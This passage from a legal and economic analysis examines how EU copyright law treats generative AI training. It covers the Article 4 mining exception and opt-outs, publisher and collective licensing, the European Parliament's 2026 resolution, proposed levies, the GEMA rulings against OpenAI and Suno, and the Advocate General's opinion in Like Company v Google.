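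This reasoning does not work in the EU. Scanning a book, unlike reading it, makes a copy, and buying a book does not give the buyer permission to copy it. As Senftleben (2025) notes in *Win-Win*, such copying needs permission or an exception, and the EU has no general fair use defence.

Buying the book gives the developer lawful access, which is one of the conditions of Article 4. The developer can then scan and mine the book for the price of one copy, unless the publisher has opted out, in which case the developer needs a licence however many copies it buys. Opting out may be simpler for a printed book than for a website, because the directive's example of machine-readable means applies only to online content. Recital 18 mentions unilateral declarations for other cases, so a notice on the copyright page might be enough.

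The difference affects the price of a licence. Where buying one copy is enough, a developer has little reason to pay more than the shop price. That limit does not apply to an opted-out book in the EU, but the developer could buy and scan the book in the United States, then offer the finished model in Europe. Whether EU law can do anything about that depends on the unresolved dispute over recital 106. Guadamuz may therefore be right about what developers will pay, even though his legal reason does not hold in the EU.

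### What publishers are selling

Developers have still signed many licences. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* cites a British Film Institute study that counted more than 79 deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. Sag values agreements with companies such as News Corp, Axel Springer and Reddit at hundreds of millions of dollars. The deals continued in 2026, and Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) reports that Reach and CNN had become Google's latest AI news partners by October. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list kept by an American rightsholder group, presents such agreements as proof of a "robust and expanding" market.

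The licensing deals prove that a market exists, but it is only partly a market for training data. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among the tokens in its training data, a year's output of the New York Times would earn about $3,200. Large news publishers get far more than that, so developers must be paying for something else. Sag says several of the deals are mainly about reliable access to content and about retrieval, where a chatbot fetches an article to answer a user's question. Reddit, for example, doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. Selhi likewise describes the deals signed by image banks and publishers as content deals, and says many of the artists she represents get nothing from them. Newton-Rex adds that some developers sign because they can see a lawsuit coming.

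Retrieval avoids two of the problems Guadamuz described. The chatbot shows users something from the article, and the developer can record which article it used. Sag accepts that the case for licensing retrieval is plausible. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that in November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective scheme along these lines. The scheme pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses and whether it credits them. An article used only to check a fact may earn less than one the product displays.

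Publishers are also trying to strengthen their bargaining position. The New York Times has joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licensing deals (Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Publishers' bargaining power is uncertain even for retrieval. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, notes that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain effectively with AI companies.

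### Collective licences

Small copyright owners could sell licences through a collecting society, so that a developer signs one contract for a whole catalogue. This would avoid much of the cost of negotiating, though the society would still have to divide the money among everyone whose work is in the catalogue.

Stim, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, launched a collective AI licence in September 2025. Its first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that makes covers and AI-generated songs. Rightsholders receive a licensing fee and a share of later revenue. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* says that technology from the company Sureel can trace each output to the works that influenced it.

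If the tracing works, it answers one of Sag's main objections. He argues that a collective licence for language models would fail because nobody can reliably tell which works influenced an output, so the society could not pay according to use. But developers must build Sureel's technology into the training, so the licence does nothing about models that already exist.

In May 2026 Stim's members voted to create a separate category of AI rights. Stim (2026) explains that all its creators are in the category unless they leave, but that no work goes into an AI licence until its creator approves it. The approval requirement protects members who object to AI, but it also means the catalogue starts empty and grows only as fast as creators approve works.

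In Britain the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has developed a licence with societies for authors and publishers. It covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval, but only for text. DACS stayed out because it could not work out where the images in a training set came from, and so could not tell whom to pay. The first phase invites publishers to opt in, and an online store is to give AI companies access to the works, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*.

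So far there is little evidence that AI licences are earning money. Stim's chair and chief executive report revenue of SEK 3.1 billion for 2025 in *When the value of music is challenged, we must drive development* (2026) and praise the AI licence, but do not say how much it earned. The CLA describes its licence to prospective customers without naming any licensee or payment. Wolters Kluwer quotes a 2025 EU Council questionnaire, which found that collecting societies' licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU".

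Selling these licences in the EU also raises a legal difficulty, because a developer doesn't need a songwriter's permission if Article 4 covers the use and the songwriter has not opted out. In *Licensing works for AI*, Viveca Still (2026) asks whether Nordic societies comply with EU rules on collective management when they extend licences to uses that an exception already allows. Even a society with a good catalogue may therefore have to make sure its members have opted out before it can sell licences.

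Guadamuz (2026) has since described a different threat to the societies in *The future of the creative industries and AI*. He argues that cafés and bars, which pay royalties for background music, could switch to AI music that has no copyright and pay nothing. He thinks most customers won't care. This would reduce the societies' ordinary income, which is far larger than anything they have reported from AI. He is making a prediction and gives no figures for how many cafés have switched.

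### What the European Parliament asked for

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on generative AI and copyright by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Its rapporteur, the German conservative Axel Voss, had also helped create the 2019 directive.

The European Parliament (2026) considers current law insufficient for licensing works to AI developers and wants an additional legal framework. It asks the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences in each sector, with support from the EU's Intellectual Property Office. These would be open to individual creators and small companies, and rightsholders could still refuse a licence or set their own price. Parliament also wants the Commission to examine payment for past training, but it opposes letting developers buy a global licence for a flat fee.

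Its most useful proposal for the photographer is that if a developer has not fully met its transparency duties, a court would presume that it used her picture unless the developer proved otherwise. She would no longer have to prove that the developer copied her picture, so her threat to sue would be more credible. The presumption might get her a settlement, but it would not make the picture more valuable as training data.

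Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports that technology companies warned the resolution would place crippling burdens on European developers. COMMUNIA called the text incoherent. The most substantial criticism came from Paul Keller, in Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026). He observes that nothing in current law stops rightsholders from negotiating collectively, but they have not done so at scale because developers can train on public content at little legal risk and have little reason to pay. Calling for more voluntary licences does not change that, and he expects the largest and best-organised rightsholders to get most of the benefit.

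Guadamuz does not seem to have written about the resolution, but the campaign group C4C quoted his July 2025 argument about the value of individual works when it criticised Voss's draft. The argument applies equally to the final text. Voluntary licensing by sector might pay HarperCollins and the record labels, but Parliament did not explain how it would pay everyone else a worthwhile sum.

Voss himself wrote in the explanatory statement to his *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that perfect, comprehensive solutions were probably no longer possible. The Commission replied in July 2026 that it would explore whether licensing needed new measures, and that payment should respect a work's market value. A picture's market value may be only 17 cents, so payment on that basis would give some creators very little.

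### Levies, taxes and grants

If most creators cannot earn money from voluntary licences, the law could impose a statutory licence, which would let developers use any work as long as they pay for it. Authors could not refuse. Wolters Kluwer sees a conflict between this and the three-step test. A licence narrow enough to pass the test would leave developers exposed to claims over what their models produce, while a broader one would probably take too much control from authors.

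Martin Senftleben argues that such a licence, if limited to copying for training, need not conflict with a work's normal exploitation, because the revenue from one work in a huge dataset is probably too small to count as part of that exploitation.

An extended collective licence is a compromise in which a collecting society negotiates for its members and the contract also covers non-members unless they opt out. Spain published a draft decree for one in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that national law cannot override Article 4, so a national scheme could only cover works whose owners had already opted out of mining. A photographer would have to opt out once to stop free mining and again to stay out of the licence.

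Keller would rather put a levy on the revenue of AI services. Developers would pay when they earn money from a model, and nobody would have to trace individual works. The levy could also apply to a model trained in Japan or the United States if the developer sells the service in Europe. Keller wants some of the money to go to projects such as Wikipedia and to public AI infrastructure. A British proposal, *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), would instead charge for major training runs and heavy use of models, and reserve the money for rightsholders and the creative economy.

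Guadamuz suggested moving further away from copyright: governments could set up grants for creators, or tax big technology companies "up to the gills" and give creators the money. He did not develop the idea and said he did not know the answer. His tax would collect money in much the same way as Keller's levy. Sag would say that a collective licence also ends up as a tax, because creators cannot be paid according to use unless that use can be traced.

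The larger difference is who gets the money. If a government collected $1 billion and paid it out by token, the novelist would again get $8.67. An equal split among the roughly 8 million people who work in the EU's cultural and creative sector would give each of them $125. Grants of $10,000 would support 100,000 people and leave the rest with nothing. Only the grants could pay for a few months' work, but someone would have to choose the recipients, who may not be the people whose works the developers used.

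A tax also needs political agreement, and EU tax measures generally require the consent of all member states. It would not satisfy creators who want to keep their work out of training data. The photographer could receive a grant without proving that anyone had copied the heron photograph, but companies could still train on it.

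## November 2025 to November 2026: whether the exception covers AI training

Opt-outs and licence fees work as described above only if Article 4 covers AI training. If it doesn't, the photographer never had to opt out, and a company that copied the heron picture for training needed her permission. Many rightsholders take this view and say the EU never meant a 2019 rule on data mining to cover generative AI.

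### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts.

The court agreed with OpenAI that the mining exception covers copying lyrics in order to analyse them. But it found that the model still contained the lyrics afterwards, because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, allowed it to reproduce them. Analysis doesn't require such a copy, so the exception did not cover it. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, reports that the mere possibility of reconstructing a work from the parameters was enough for the court. The post objects that this treats statistical representations as if they were fixed copies.

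Guadamuz also disagrees with the court about memorisation. He wrote on TechnoLlama in December 2025 that the dividing line should be "at the outputs, not the inputs". He thinks the law permits training and that liability arises if the model then reproduces a work. Models with effective guardrails against reproduction, he wrote, "should be in the clear".

A company might add a filter that reliably stops its chatbot from giving users the lyrics of a song it has memorised. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the company would still have an unlawful copy of the song in its model, but under Guadamuz's it would have done nothing wrong, because nobody receives the lyrics.

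### The December essay

Most of the December essay is about the more basic claim that the exception doesn't cover training at all. Guadamuz admits that he may have helped spread it. In a 2023 paper he wrote that the drafters had a "very specific type of data mining" in mind, and that people repeatedly cited the fight against disease and the development of new medicines to justify the exceptions. Other papers cited the sentence, and he seemed to be saying that medical research was the only reason for the exceptions. He says he never doubted that the exceptions covered AI training, and did not foresee how strongly parts of the copyright industries would resist.

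His case against the idea has four steps, starting with the legislative history. When the Council introduced Article 4 in 2018, it wrote of "unleashing the potential of artificial intelligence". Parliament said in its press release on the directive's adoption that the mining provisions would help develop data analytics and AI. Computer-generated pictures such as *The Next Rembrandt* were already famous. This history refutes the claim that the legislators had never thought about AI. It is weaker evidence that they had thought about models whose output competes with the works they were trained on, because none of the passages he quotes mentions such models.

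Guadamuz then stresses that the words "any" and "not limited to" make the definition of mining in Article 2(2) broad. Training a model records statistical relationships between words or pixels, so he thinks it easily fits the definition. This argument doesn't depend on the history, because legislators often write broad rules so that courts can apply them to technology nobody has invented yet.

Third, Guadamuz argues that two German courts agree with him. The Munich court does, since it said that language models "generally fall within the scope" of the mining exceptions. The Hamburg ruling in the LAION case supports him less directly. LAION had downloaded pictures to check them against their descriptions, and the court held that this comparison was mining. It rejected the argument that mining could not include AI because nobody had considered AI in 2019, but its remarks on commercial training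 under Article 4 were not binding. Guadamuz acknowledges this but still counts the ruling as confirmation.

Finally, he returns to his March 2024 argument that it would make little sense for the AI Act to require developers to respect opt-outs from Article 4 if the article never applied to them. Recital 105 adds that developers may use mining techniques "extensively" to retrieve and analyse content. This is his strongest step, but the Hamburg court relied on it too, so the third and fourth steps overlap. The AI Act also shows only that the exception can apply to copying for AI development, not that every copy made along the way is lawful. The Munich court accepted that the exception covers training but still ruled against OpenAI.

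### Two objections

Nicola Lucchi argues in a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee that the mining exception was not designed for generative training, which uses the expression in works to produce new expression. This historical objection is stronger than the version Guadamuz attacks, because legislators who knew about AI could still have been thinking of software that finds facts in scientific papers, not software that writes songs. The study also gives some reason to doubt his reading of the definition, since EU courts consider a provision's purpose as well as its words.

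It weakens his argument from the AI Act much less, because by 2024 the legislature knew what generative AI was and chose to apply the Article 4 opt-out to it. Lucchi's study also recommends changing the law, and it makes a good case for doing so. Its case that the present law already excludes training is weaker.

Eleonora Rosati's objection would apply even if all four of Guadamuz's steps were correct. She argues that every copyright exception, including the one for mining, must satisfy the three-step test. Training might therefore count as mining and still be unlawful if it conflicts with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably prejudices their owners. Recent licensing deals support her argument. If developers pay for training data, selling it looks like a normal way to exploit a work, and free training displaces some of those sales.

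The usual reply is that owners who want to sell licences can opt out and then sell them. This works for a newspaper, but not for a photographer whose portfolio service controls robots.txt. In LAION, the Hamburg Regional Court briefly considered the three-step test and thought that possible competition from AI-generated pictures did not make it unlawful to compile a dataset. It left open whether this also applies to training. Guadamuz lists the test among the questions that "deserve serious engagement" but does not discuss it in his essay, so his claim that the matter is "beyond reasonable doubt" can only be about whether training counts as mining.

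### The hearing in Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice arose from a chatbot's summary of a news article. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free, advertising-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and critics who feared for the environment, neither of which was in the article.

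Like Company says Google used its articles both to train Gemini and to answer users. It relies on the press publishers' right rather than copyright. Article 15 of the DSM Directive gives publishers this right over the online use of their publications by internet services. In April 2025 a Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

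In March 2026, Guadamuz wrote on TechnoLlama about the hearing. Google argued that Hungarian law might govern Gemini's answers in Hungary but could not govern training done elsewhere. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General in the case, suggested that the Court might have to look at the whole chain of actions to determine where the damage occurred. He compared the chain to printing a book without permission in one country and distributing it in another. His suggestion resembles Rosati's argument that mining abroad can be part of a process that ends in Europe.

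Guadamuz was alarmed enough to stop the recording and watch the exchange again. He gave several reasons for keeping training and output apart:

- Training may be lawful in the country where it happens, even if the same act would infringe copyright in another.
- A chatbot may not use its training data for a given answer at all, because it often retrieves pages from the live web.
- If courts treat everything as one act, they could find an infringement in an answer that reproduces nothing, just because of how the developer trained the model.

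The point about retrieval fits the dolphin case particularly well. Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues (2026) note in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that the training data for the relevant version of Gemini ended in February 2023, five months before the dolphin article appeared. Guadamuz is one of the paper's six authors, and Google funded the paper.

### Whether a model contains copies

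Guadamuz also argued on technical grounds that Szpunar's book analogy fails, because training produces a model rather than another copy of the book, and in his view the model holds no copies "as such". He preferred the comparison of someone who reads a book in one country, then recites or summarises it in another.

The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because a person can recite a book only after memorising it. The law does not treat a person's memory as a copy, but a model is a computer file that a company can duplicate and sell. EU law defines reproduction as copying "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". An MP3 file also contains only numbers, and it can be a copy of a song.

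Unlike an MP3, a model can give back only a small part of what it was trained on. Bonadio and colleagues say memorisation is fairly rare and mostly affects material that occurs many times in the data, such as famous poems and lyrics. Guadamuz's premise is therefore probably right for most works but doubtful for the songs in the Munich case. The Munich ruling also does little for the photographer, because a heron picture that appears once among billions of others is unlikely to be in the model in any form she could prove.

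The Munich court went further in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. The case concerned six works, including "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". According to Conventus Law, the court held that a model memorises a work, even without an exact copy, if its parameters incorporate at least part of the content and not just the patterns a model normally extracts.

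Guadamuz mostly approved of the ruling in TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno* post of August 2026. He agreed that there is an infringement if a model "is capable of producing" a substantial reproduction of a work in its training data, whether through stored copies or memorisation. This is close to what the Munich court had said about OpenAI, but hard to reconcile with his December position, because the company with the lyrics filter has a model that is capable of producing the song even though the filter prevents it from doing so.

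He still thinks courts should look at outputs, because nobody can know in advance whether a model has memorised a work. That is a sensible rule of evidence, but if a lyric in the output proves that the model memorised it, the memorisation happened before anyone typed a prompt.

His main complaint about the evidence was that GEMA had prompted Suno with each song's title, complete lyrics and a broad genre, which ordinary users rarely do. He wants courts to be suspicious of such prompts. The complaint is fair about the lyrics, which GEMA supplied. But GEMA did not supply the tunes, and the court compared the music at length before it found the outputs too similar to the originals.

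The court gave two other reasons why Suno could not rely on the mining exception. It found that Suno had ripped recordings from YouTube and so lacked lawful access to them, and that the rightsholders had validly opted out.

Pinsent Masons explain that the Munich court applied German law to the operation of Suno's music generator in Germany and US law to its training, which took place in the United States. The court concluded that the training was not fair use and ordered Suno to stop copying the songs in the United States to train its models. Guadamuz doubts that this part of the ruling will survive, or that an American court would enforce it. His separation of training from output also does not necessarily protect developers who train abroad, since the court treated the two separately and ruled against Suno on both.

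European law may have a simpler way to reach foreign developers. If a memorised song is in the model, a company that puts the model on a German server makes a copy of the song in Germany. It wouldn't matter where the training happened or whether recital 106 of the AI Act has legal force. This approach would apply only to works that the model has memorised.

### The Advocate General's opinion

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two training questions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication.

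He answered them anyway, in case the Court wanted his view. He thinks the Article 4 exception generally permits using protected works for training. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) lists the limits he set. Developers must not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, get around technical protection or ignore valid opt-outs. Robots.txt is a suitable way to opt out, and even terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

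This supports the main point of Guadamuz's December essay, but not the argument that he and his co-authors put first in their article on the case, which was that training is not reproduction as such. They relied on the exception only as a fallback. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, takes the view that training does involve reproduction and so needs the exception. If training were not reproduction, it would need no exception, and a developer could train on a work even if its owner had opted out. The developer would still need an exception for the copies it made when it downloaded the works.

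Szpunar also rejected the objection based on the three-step test, finding that the exception passes all three steps. He did so even though, as Schrepel notes, he accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. These facts help Rosati most. Szpunar also said that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such, and that licensing works individually would involve considerable transaction costs. The point about transaction costs is close to Guadamuz's argument about licensing.

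Szpunar's opinion is not binding, and he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. If the Court follows his advice, it will not rule on training in this case. It would also leave open whether a trained model is a copy and whether EU law can apply to training abroad, since he discusses both in the same part of the opinion as training.

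### When a chatbot retrieves the news

Szpunar wanted the Court to concentrate on Gemini's answers. He considers live retrieval an online use of the article, so the press publishers' right applies. But that right protects the way an article is written and not the facts in it. A chatbot may therefore repeat the news about the dolphins. Google can infringe the publisher's right in two situations:

- The chatbot gets the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall or an effective technical block on scraping.
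- The answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented this as a defeat for Google. Yet Szpunar thought that Like Company's own example probably did not infringe, and that Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures. In that example, the chatbot's answer included an invented swimming pool, so it was hardly a close copy of the article. Bonadio and colleagues had called the same answer an accurate summary of the article's key information.

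The opinion treats training and answers separately, as Guadamuz had hoped after the hearing. His rule that liability should arise from the output covers the second situation but not the first. A chatbot that gets past a paywall can infringe the publisher's right by the way it obtained the article, even if its answer contains only facts.

Szpunar also disagrees with Guadamuz and his co-authors, who concluded that users, not providers, are responsible for what a chatbot produces. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Making users liable would be of little use to publishers, because they would have to sue individual users who asked about the news.

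In his November 2026 post *So Long, and Thanks for All the Training Data*, Guadamuz described the opinion as "filled with very interesting analysis". The judges have begun deliberating. When the opinion came out, they had not set a date for the judgment.

### Whether publishers can refuse

Szpunar believes his interpretation gives publishers "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Publishers can block scrapers and charge for access, and they can sue if an answer is too close to the original.

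Thibault Schrepel, who writes about competition law, thinks the opinion itself undermines this. When Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers consent to retrieval by leaving their articles open, he pointed out that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. That would badly hurt Like Company, which depends on visitors to sell advertising, while Google could answer most questions from another site.

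Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion and found that 18 have no citation. He accepts that several are standard and that a missing citation doesn't make them wrong. His more serious complaint is that Szpunar cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined negotiations between publishers and Google since 2020. The European Commission had also opened an investigation into the same conduct eleven months before the opinion.

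Publishers could sue whether or not they block anyone. But Google can avoid most such claims by having Gemini stick to the facts and stay further from the original wording, and it would then have little reason to pay. A shared robots.txt signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect would not help publishers much here either, because, as KIberblick points out, it covers only training and not the retrieval of articles to answer questions.
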